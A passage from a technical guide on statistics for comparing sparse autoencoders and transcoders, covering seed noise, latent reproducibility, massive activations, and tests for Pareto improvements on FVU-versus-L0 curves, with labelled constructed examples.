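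Varying the seed also doesn't capture differences between evaluation pipelines. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) varied the procedure for producing autointerp scores on two language models and found that the choice of procedure dominated the variance. Two autointerp scores from different papers can therefore differ by much more than 0.016 even if the dictionaries are equally good.

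### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose we score two SAEs once each, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the difference between the scores is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If we knew $\sigma$ and the noise were normal, the scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$, only 5% of the time.

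In practice we have only an estimate $s$ from a few runs. Five runs give a rough one, with a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ from about $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. Student's t distribution allows for this uncertainty. With $5 - 1 = 4$ degrees of freedom, its cut-off is 2.776 instead of 1.96, and the minimum reliable difference is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

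For SCR with 500 latents, $s$ is 0.022, so two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 0.086.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each method, the variance of the difference between the two averages is $2\sigma^2/S$. We can now estimate $s$ from the runs of both methods together, and each method contributes $S - 1$ degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

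Chanin gives this formula but states thresholds of roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, whereas the formula gives $2.27s$ and $1.46s$. The stated values equal $t/\sqrt{S}$, so the calculation seems to have left out the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

| Runs of each method | $t$ cut-off | Threshold by the formula | Threshold as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.303 | 4.30 $s$ | |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27 $s$ | 1.6 $s$ |
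| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46 $s$ | 1.0 $s$ |
| 9 | 2.120 | 1.00 $s$ | |

A threshold of $1.0s$ therefore requires nine runs of each method, not five. With two runs of each, the threshold is higher than the $3.93s$ for single scores, because the noise in the single-score case is estimated from five earlier runs.

The missing factor can change a conclusion. Here are invented FVU values for two methods at the same L0, with three training seeds each:

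| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 22.3% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| Newer method | 21.2% | 21.7% | 21.6% | 21.5% |

The newer method wins on every seed, by 0.5 points on average. The standard deviation within each method is 0.26 points, so the threshold is 0.60 points and the gap could still be noise. With the stated factor of 1.6, the threshold would be 0.42 points, and the gap would wrongly count as reliable. Five seeds with the same standard deviation would lower the correct threshold to 0.39 points, which is below the gap.

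The new rule for cross-layer transcoders from Zhuo and colleagues lowered FVU by 0.57 points. According to the formula, with three training runs of each method, that gap would be reliable only if the standard deviation between runs were below 0.25 points.

The formula works for both evaluation seeds and training seeds, but $s$ must be calculated from runs that vary whichever kind of seed the claim is about. A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two methods are equal, because with three runs each, a real but modest improvement can easily fall below it.

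### Four variants and three training seeds

Chanin measured training noise using four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each version drew the sizes of its inner dictionaries at random at every training step, and the versions differed only in how many sizes they drew, from one to four. Researchers often need to compare variants this similar. Chanin trained each version from three seeds on 300 million tokens and scored nine checkpoints from each run, which gave 108 scores per metric.

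Chanin then split the variation in each metric into three parts: the variance between the averages of the four versions, which is the signal, the variance between seeds of the same version, and the variance between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, the signal's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded it.

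| Metric | Share from version | Share from training seed | Share from checkpoint | Clears the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of latents alive | 78% | 0% | 22% | Yes |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% | Yes |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% | Yes |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% | Yes |
| Prediction loss | 16% | 12% | 72% | No |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% | No |
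| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% | No |

The other three successes were squared error, cosine similarity and sae-probes with five latents. Chanin counts squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the fraction of latents alive as reconstruction metrics. The first three of these measure nearly the same thing, so the benchmark could distinguish fewer than seven separate qualities.

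The training seed contributed almost nothing to the variation in explained variance, and all three seeds ranked the four versions in the same order, so seed noise is a small concern for trade-off curves that use FVU. The checkpoint's large share of the variation is partly real improvement during training. Seed noise is a much bigger problem for downstream scores such as sparse probing with one latent, where a different version won with each seed. Nine of the 34 metrics had three different winners, but we can conclude little from that count alone, because three winners picked at random would all differ 38% of the time.

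Curves that use loss recovered are less reliable. Neither the prediction loss with the reconstruction in place nor a related measure, the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, met the standard. Each measure's rankings still agreed fairly well across seeds, with average rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.87. A paper that relies on loss recovered should therefore train more seeds than one that relies on FVU.

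These shares show only that seed noise in explained variance was small compared with the differences between these four versions. They don't give the noise in points of FVU, so we can't use them to judge whether a half-point gain on another model is real. With only three seeds, the shares are also imprecise. Researchers can measure the noise in their own set-up by training each method with at least three seeds at one or two operating points.

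Differences are easier to detect when the SAEs are less alike. Chanin also compared four SAEs, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, with one training seed each. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE, after removing the overall trend. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, 1.8 for autointerp and 0.7 for RAVEL isolation, which combines two of RAVEL's other scores. When the ratio is below 1, the winner can depend on which checkpoint we score. The high ratio for explained variance is partly expected, because doubling $k$ should lower the reconstruction error.

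Seed noise can also exceed the effect that researchers want to demonstrate. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used directions from 15 BatchTopK SAEs to alter the behaviour of a model of astronomical data. At the same width and sparsity, changing only the random seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points. Two of the 15 SAEs beat a much simpler method, which takes the difference between two average activations. A team that had trained only one of those two would have reported a success.

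### The same FVU from different latents

Even when FVU hardly changes between training seeds, the latents can change a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. They then paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in another, choosing the pairs that maximised the total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

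By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to find.

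Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls with more latents or more active latents and rises with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs. A comparison of reproducibility therefore needs to match width, L0 and training data, just as a comparison of FVU does.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked each latent in one SAE against the other 95, using only the decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the model, width and matching rule were different. They also compared several types of SAE at similar L0:

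| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

On a trade-off curve, TopK would beat ReLU by about six points, but the curve would not show that TopK's latents are less reproducible. This trade-off between performance and reproducibility may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE but needed several training runs instead of one.

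Their results also suggest why FVU stays steady while the latents change. The unstable latents activated less often than the stable ones, and deleting them did much less damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many. The unstable latents also occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided those regions differently. An artificial example with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane produced the same pattern. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well.

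### Reproducibility takes longer than reconstruction

Similarity scores also need a baseline. With thousands of directions to choose from, even a random direction will have a somewhat similar match. For example, if we compare a random direction with 16,000 others in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 on average. This average is higher in a space with fewer dimensions.

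*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares trained SAEs with random dictionaries in this way. In short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised the similarity. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found the same delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline.

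Data has a similar effect at more realistic sizes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as the full SAE. But only 2% of latents closely matched the full SAE's latents after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. So a flat FVU curve is good evidence that reconstruction has converged, but not that the latents have.

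More training doesn't solve the problem completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of latents still appeared in almost no other run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Position* that suitable architectures and training choices can make latents highly consistent, with TopK SAEs as an example. They want papers to report consistency as a standard measure. Both groups can be right if the instability depends heavily on the set-up.

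### Massive activations

One fairly clear cause of instability is massive activations, a few extremely large activation values that language models produce, mostly on particular tokens. In the middle layers of many models, these values put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the ten models they studied.

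A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component in many equally good ways. For example, if the dominant direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, one SAE might combine latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each with a value of 0.83. The parts outside the dominant direction cancel and leave $(1, 0, 0)$. Another SAE might use $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ with the same values. Both reconstructions are perfect and use two active latents, but each latent in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either latent in the second.

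These latents look very important because deleting one breaks the cancellation and disrupts the model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they deleted each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more reproducible, which agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues, but the pattern reversed at the very top of the ranking, where researchers often pick latents to study.

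An L1 penalty discourages the cancelling pairs. In the example, their values add up to 1.67, whereas a single latent along the dominant direction would need a value of only 1. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell from 13.94% to 13.87%, so SAEs trained with and without the penalty would be at almost the same point on a trade-off curve.

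They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, the shared proportion stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain most of the disagreement about the most important latents, but not about the rest.

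The same direction can distort FVU. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and multiplying by $1 - w_1$ shrinks the second. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Lowering that 33% to 30% would be a substantial improvement, but it would reduce the total FVU by only about 0.003 percentage points. On models like this, researchers should also report FVU without the dominant direction and measure the noise on that figure.

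### Transcoders and circuits

Transcoders also vary between seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied a similar test to pairs of transcoders that differed only in their initial weights, all trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In most set-ups, more than half of the shared latents corresponded to single neurons of the original MLP block, which a researcher could have studied without a transcoder. Widening the transcoders added few shared latents. A wider transcoder may well have a lower FVU, but these results give little reason to expect its additional latents to appear in a second run.

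Instability in the latents carries over to the circuits built from them. An attribution graph maps how latents influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measured how much of such a graph survives a change of training seed. Only 20% of decoder directions in one SAE could be matched to a single direction in the other, but combinations of a few directions reproduced 85% of the graph's squared size on the latents selected for one seed's graph. That figure dropped to 47% when the other graph kept only its own selected latents, as published graphs normally do. Most of the loss came from latents just below the cut-off for inclusion, since adding back the nearest tenth of the excluded latents recovered 73% of it. Anyone who draws conclusions from such a graph should therefore check how much it changes with a second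 training seed and a slightly looser cut-off.

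## Deciding whether one curve beats another

The minimum reliable difference shows whether two methods differ at one operating point. A Pareto improvement covers a range of sparsity levels, so testing for it requires combining comparisons at several of them.

### Three strengths of claim

Papers use the phrase for claims of different strengths:

| Claim | What it says about the new method |
|---|---|
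| Point claim | FVU is lower at one named L0 |
| Pareto claim | Over a stated range of L0, FVU is no higher anywhere and lower somewhere |
| Uniform claim | FVU is lower at every L0 in the range |

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) defines similar grades for algorithms that search for good trade-offs. One set of results is "better" than another if it matches or beats every member of the other set and the two sets aren't equivalent. It "dominates" the other set if it beats every member.

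A claim that one method beats another at a single L0 needs one test and no correction, provided that the team chose the L0 before seeing the results. A team that tests five L0 values and reports the best one has run five tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests independent, at least one test would show a significant difference about 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five tests uses a threshold of 1% instead of 5%.

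A uniform claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the new method has to pass every test and luck in one isn't enough. But real improvements often fail at least one test. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, five independent tests will all detect it only 33% of the time.

The Pareto claim is that FVU is lower at some L0 and no higher at any L0. The first part needs the correction, because a gain at any single L0 would satisfy it. The second part must hold at every L0, so it needs no correction. It does need a margin, because no experiment can prove that a difference is exactly zero. The team should choose the margin in advance, as the largest increase in FVU it considers unimportant. At each L0, the 95% confidence interval for the increase must then lie entirely below the margin.

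### A worked test

Here is a constructed example with three training seeds per method at each L0. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 percentage points throughout.

| L0 | Older method | Newer method | Gain in points | Above 0.45 (one test) | Above 0.75 (five tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.0% | 29.0% | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 24.5% | 23.8% | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 20.0% | 19.7% | 0.3 | No | No |
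| 160 | 16.5% | 16.5% | 0 | No | No |
| 320 | 14.0% | 14.2% | −0.2 | No | No |

The threshold for one test is $2.776 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.45 points. For five tests, the $t$ cut-off rises from 2.776 to 4.604, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points.

The point claim holds at an L0 of 20, even if the team picked that value after seeing the results. At an L0 of 40, it holds only if the team chose that value in advance. The uniform claim fails because the newer method has no gain at an L0 of 160 and a small loss at 320.

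The Pareto claim requires the newer method's FVU to be lower somewhere and no higher anywhere. The gain at L0 20 meets the first condition. At L0 320, however, the newer method's FVU is 0.2 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.25 points lower to 0.65 points higher. The second condition therefore fails with a margin of half a point, because the interval extends beyond it. It would pass with a margin of one point, but that margin would treat a loss as large as the method's best gain as unimportant. With a reasonable margin, the results support only the point claim.

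A narrower range would support a stronger claim. From L0 20 to 80 there are only three tests, so the corrected threshold is 0.65 points, and the gains at 20 and 40 both exceed it. At 80, the upper end of the confidence interval is an increase of 0.15 points, so the Pareto claim holds with a margin of 0.2 points. A team could make this claim if it had chosen the range beforehand, but not if it dropped the higher L0 values because of the results.

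These thresholds are based on a separate noise estimate at each L0, from only six runs. If the noise is the same at every L0, we can pool all 30 runs, which lowers the corrected threshold to 0.46 points, so the gain at L0 40 also counts as reliable. The Pareto claim still fails with a half-point margin. Pooling also requires checking that the noise is similar across the L0 range. In pruned networks, the noise changed near the compression ratio where accuracy collapsed.

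### A difference that isn't significant

The test doesn't show that the methods are comparable from L0 80 upwards, because three seeds per method would miss a true gain of 0.3 points at L0 80 about 70% of the time. Five seeds per method would lower the threshold for one test to 0.29 points, and nine would lower it to just under 0.20. If the averages stayed the same, more seeds would therefore confirm the gain at L0 80 and then the loss at L0 320, which would show that the curves cross.

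*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and notes that even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough data. It recommends reporting the size of each difference with a confidence interval rather than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". A claim of Pareto improvement still needs a yes or no, but readers can apply their own margin if a paper that makes such a claim reports the intervals.

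Brzozowski and Chung, for example, fix the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at one. In their abstract, they claim Pareto improvements on the SAEBench benchmarks. But on Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training scored slightly higher on SCR, the test of removing a misleading cue, up to an L0 of about 110. On Pythia-160M, P-anneal SAEs recovered slightly more loss without the constraint at the highest sparsity levels. Both exceptions may be noise, especially since SCR is an unreliable metric. But to support a Pareto claim on these metrics, Brzozowski and Chung would need to show that any real disadvantage is smaller than a stated margin.

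### The area between two curves

Researchers often want one number to summarise a whole curve, particularly when they compare many methods. The simplest is the average vertical gap, the area between the curves divided by the width of the range. In the constructed example, the gap averages 0.35 points in favour of the newer method when L0 is on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis it averages only 0.11 points, because more than half the width lies between L0 160 and 320, where the newer method falls behind.

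The average gap is less noisy than the individual gaps. With pooled noise, the threshold for the logarithmic average is about 0.16 points, so the 0.35-point gain is clearly reliable. But it doesn't establish a Pareto improvement, because the gains at low L0 outweigh the deficit at an L0 of 320 in the average.

### Hypervolume

Optimisation researchers often score a set of trade-offs by its hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a chosen reference point. For a sparse dictionary method, it is the area covering every combination of L0 and FVU that at least one of the method's dictionaries matches or beats. The reference point sets the highest L0 and FVU that count.

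The main advantage of hypervolume is that a set that is better in Zitzler and colleagues' sense always has a larger one, provided that the points making it better lie within the reference limits. But a curve with a larger hypervolume isn't always better in that sense, because the two curves may cross. When they do, the reference point may determine which curve wins. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolume can be very sensitive to this choice. It sets each coordinate at the worst value among the best trade-offs found, plus a tenth of their range. In the constructed example, that rule puts the reference point at an L0 of 350 and an FVU of 30.5%.

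| Reference L0 | Older method's hypervolume | Newer method's hypervolume | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 3,825 | 3,891 | Newer |
| 1,000 | 14,550 | 14,486 | Older |

Raising the L0 limit gives more weight to the dictionary with the lowest FVU, which belongs to the older method, even though nobody measured anything above L0 320. The choice of reference FVU also affects the comparison, since 25% would exclude both dictionaries at L0 20, where the newer method has its largest gain. A paper that reports hypervolume therefore has to state the reference point and whether L0 is on a logarithmic axis.

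### The average saving in L0

Engineers who compare video codecs have a similar problem. A codec compresses video, trading bitrate (data per second) against picture quality. Since 2001, engineers have summarised the gap between two codecs' quality-bitrate curves with the Bjøntegaard delta. *Beyond Bjøntegaard* (2022) explains that it can measure either the average vertical gap, which is the gain in quality at equal bitrate, or the average horizontal gap, which is the saving in bitrate at equal quality. For dictionaries, the horizontal version gives the average saving in L0 at equal fidelity.

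The calculation starts by interpolating each method's measured points to get $\ln L(q)$, the logarithm of the L0 needed to reach fidelity $q$. It then averages the difference between the methods over the range from $q_1$ to $q_2$ that both of them cover, and converts the result to a percentage:

$$\Delta = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{q_2-q_1}\int_{q_1}^{q_2}\bigl[\ln L_{\text{new}}(q)-\ln L_{\text{old}}(q)\bigr]\,dq\right)-1$$

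A negative result means the new method needs fewer active latents. The logarithm makes the result independent of the units, as *C3* (2023) notes for bitrate.

We also have to choose a scale for fidelity. Herglotz, Och and colleagues found in *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (2023) that interpolation fails for quality scores that level off near their maximum. For one such score, SSIM, they recommend using $-10\log_{10}(1-\mathrm{SSIM})$. Explained variance levels off in the same way, so the natural equivalent is the logarithm of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

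On that scale, with straight lines between measured points, the newer method in the constructed example saves 4.9% of active latents on average. On plain FVU the saving would be 6.0%. Both figures hide the reversal, which is clear when we compare the methods at separate levels of fidelity:

| FVU | L0 of newer method | L0 of older method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.0% | 20 | 22.5 | −11% |
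| 23.8% | 40 | 44.2 | −9% |
| 19.7% | 80 | 84.5 | −5% |
| 16.5% | 160 | 160 | 0% |
| 14.2% | 320 | 301 | +6% |

Herglotz and colleagues found the same problem in real codecs. In one illustrative example, a coding tool changed the bitrate by −0.08% on average, but whether it saved or wasted data depended on the picture quality. For another tool, the average was 14%, while the actual differences ranged from 5% to 20%. They recommend plotting the difference at every quality level, as the table above does for five levels of FVU. Averaging over many videos can hide still more. *Constructing Per-Shot Bitrate Ladders using Visual Information Fidelity* (2024) reports that even the mean and standard deviation of the savings were not enough to compare two techniques.

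The Bjøntegaard delta also has an interpolation error. Herglotz and colleagues measured it by comparing results from a few points with those from every available setting. In tests of single coding tools, the average error was 0.47 percentage points with two points per curve, 0.09 with three, 0.08 with four and 0.044 with six. Errors were larger in comparisons between different codecs. In one case, only one of a codec's four points lay in the range where the curves overlapped, and the estimated saving was 49% instead of 43%. To measure this error for dictionaries, researchers would need to train a few extra ones between their usual L0 values.

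### No single score can show a Pareto improvement

Zitzler and colleagues proved that no score that rates each set of trade-offs separately, and no finite combination of such scores, can reliably show that one set is better than another. Most can show at best that a set isn't worse, meaning that it is either better or impossible to rank. Comparing two hypervolumes therefore can't establish a Pareto improvement. Neither can a single ratio like the one in *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, which reports that Gated SAEs beat the baseline "by a factor of around 2.7".

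Well-designed numbers calculated from both sets together can avoid this limit. A simple one is the largest gap by which the new method falls behind the other at any measured L0, which is 0.2 points in the constructed example. If a paper reports this gap next to the average saving, readers can see that the curves may cross. The gap is also noisy, so it needs a confidence interval.

### Pairing the runs

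Some of the noise in a comparison comes from conditions that affect both methods. For example, an unlucky order of training tokens may raise the FVU of both. If we train the two methods on the same order and subtract their scores, that part cancels. With standard deviation $s$ for each method and correlation $\rho$ between paired scores, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

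A correlation of 0.75 halves it, compared with unpaired runs.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) strongly recommends pairing runs of the methods being compared. The two runs in a pair should share as much as possible, including the training data, its order and the evaluation text, but these should change from one pair to the next. Two dictionaries of the same shape can also share their initial weights. If the architectures differ, sharing the seed for the initial weights probably won't help much, but it does no harm.

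Pairing can make a real difference harder to detect when there are few runs. Three pairs give three differences, so the paired $t$ test has 2 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and its cut-off rises from 2.776 to 4.303. Pairing then reduces the smallest difference that counts as significant only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.58. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is enough. The team should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the results.

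SAEBench's fixed training order is good for pairing, but a comparison that uses only one order can't show whether another would favour a different method. Bouthillier and colleagues describe the general problem with a formula. If $k$ runs share some fixed condition, and their scores have variance $V$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

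More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches $\rho V$. In their experiments on five tasks, any number of runs that differed only in initial weights was equivalent to at most about two fully independent runs. The choice of data usually mattered more than the initial weights.

### How many runs

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a test based on the share of pairs that the new method wins. It calculates a confidence interval for that share by bootstrap, drawing new sets of pairs from the observed ones with replacement. The new method counts as better if the interval's lower end is above 50%, which rules out chance, and its upper end is above 75%, which rules out improvements too small to matter.

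They checked this test in simulations based on their five tasks, with 50 runs per method except where the table says otherwise:

| Rule for declaring a winner | False winners | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Higher average by a fixed amount, typical of published gains | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of pairs won | about 5% | about 30% |

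Averages did badly here because the threshold was fixed at about two standard deviations of a single run. A $t$ test avoids this problem by adjusting its threshold to the noise and the number of runs.

The test needs 29 runs of each method to keep both kinds of error at 5% for a method that wins 75% of pairs. If the noise is normal, winning 75% of pairs corresponds to a gain of about one standard deviation, or 0.2 points in the constructed example. The gain of 1.0 point at L0 20 is five standard deviations, so three seeds were enough to detect it.

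The bootstrap fails with very few runs. If the new method wins all three pairs, every resampled set also contains only wins, and the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 100% to 100%. Yet if the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win all three pairs an eighth of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues studied how many runs are needed to evaluate algorithms in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, a benchmark for which most papers had used three or five runs. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the median score across games reliably. They recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs fewer runs.

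They also recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game and recalculates the overall score. In their tests, the intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. In an example with only one task in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs to be accurate. For dictionaries, operating points would replace games, and the overall score could be the area between the curves or the average saving in L0.

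Comparing FVU may take fewer runs than comparing game scores, since Chanin found that training seeds contributed almost nothing to the variation in explained variance. Confirming a small gain still takes a lot of compute. Testing two methods at five L0 values requires 30 dictionaries with three seeds per setting, or 290 with 29 seeds. At the three hours per SAE that *Multilingual Steering by Design* reports, this is 90 or 870 GPU-hours. Teams can save compute by using three seeds everywhere and adding more at the L0 values where the claim is most doubtful. They should fix the number of extra seeds in advance, because stopping as soon as a gap becomes significant would too often identify a winner when the methods perform equally well.

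Experiments take much longer if researchers repeat tuning for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 separately tuned runs, but only 21 hours when they tuned once and varied everything else. They consider the faster design good enough for most comparisons, although in some tasks its 100 runs were only as useful as two separately tuned runs.

Some tests compare whole curves without reducing each to one number. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) proposed tests of this kind that don't assume normal noise. A simple version shuffles the method labels among the curves and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With three curves per method there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 10%. With four curves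 per method there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 3%.

Comparing many methods or metrics also requires a larger correction. SAEBench's seven architectures form 21 pairs, and testing every pair at six L0 values takes 126 tests. With three seeds, the Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold from 2.3 to 8.9 standard deviations, so it's better to name a few important comparisons in advance. Chanin found that rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of only 0.08 when the SAEs were similar, so a team that tries enough metrics will probably find one that favours its method.

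### Tokens, layers and models

The right unit to count as one sample in a significance test depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply. SAEBench measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. With so many tokens, even a tiny difference between two dictionaries can look significant, but that only shows that one trained dictionary is better than the other on similar text.

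Even for that claim, the tokens aren't independent, because tokens from the same text resemble one another. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ within sequences of $m$ tokens, $n$ tokens are equivalent to $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 410,000 tokens are equivalent to about 56,000. It is safer to calculate one score per sequence and treat each sequence as one observation.

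For a claim about a method on one layer of one model, the units are training runs. For a claim about language models in general, they are models, because layers of the same model also tend to give similar results. In this invented example, a new method is tested on four layers of each of three models:

| Model | Gain in FVU at four layers (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.1 |
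| B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.2, 0.0, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 |

The average gain is 0.43 points. If we treat the three models as the units, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 2.0 points. This is the right interval for predicting the average gain on other models, since most of the variation is between models. Testing more layers of model A would hardly narrow it. Treating the 12 layers as independent gives a narrower interval, from 0.10 to 0.77 points, which makes the method appear to work in general.

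Few papers can include enough models for a formal test across models. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the usual tests across datasets have little power with three to five datasets, and the same applies to models. With five models, the common Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't reach a two-sided p-value below 6%, even if the new method does better on all five. As an alternative, Bouthillier and colleagues describe accepting a method only if it improves results on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. For dictionaries, this would mean testing each model separately and naming the models and layers in the claim.

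## Comparing transcoders with autoencoders and with each other

When both methods are SAEs, they start from the same vector, and L0 counts everything they add to the reconstruction except a constant bias. Neither is guaranteed when one method is a transcoder, so these comparisons need additional controls.

### Different inputs

An SAE receives its target as input, whereas a transcoder has to predict it. Their FVU values are still comparable if the target is the same, so the SAE should reconstruct the MLP output and have the same width, L0 and training tokens as the transcoder.

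Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream instead, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Paulo and colleagues point out that a skip transcoder can also cover the residual stream if we add the identity matrix to its linear path. But this conversion changes FVU a lot. If the MLP output has a tenth of the variance of the residual stream after it, an FVU of 30% on the MLP output becomes 3% on the residual stream. This is because the identity matrix passes the rest of the stream through without any latents, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the whole stream from its latents.

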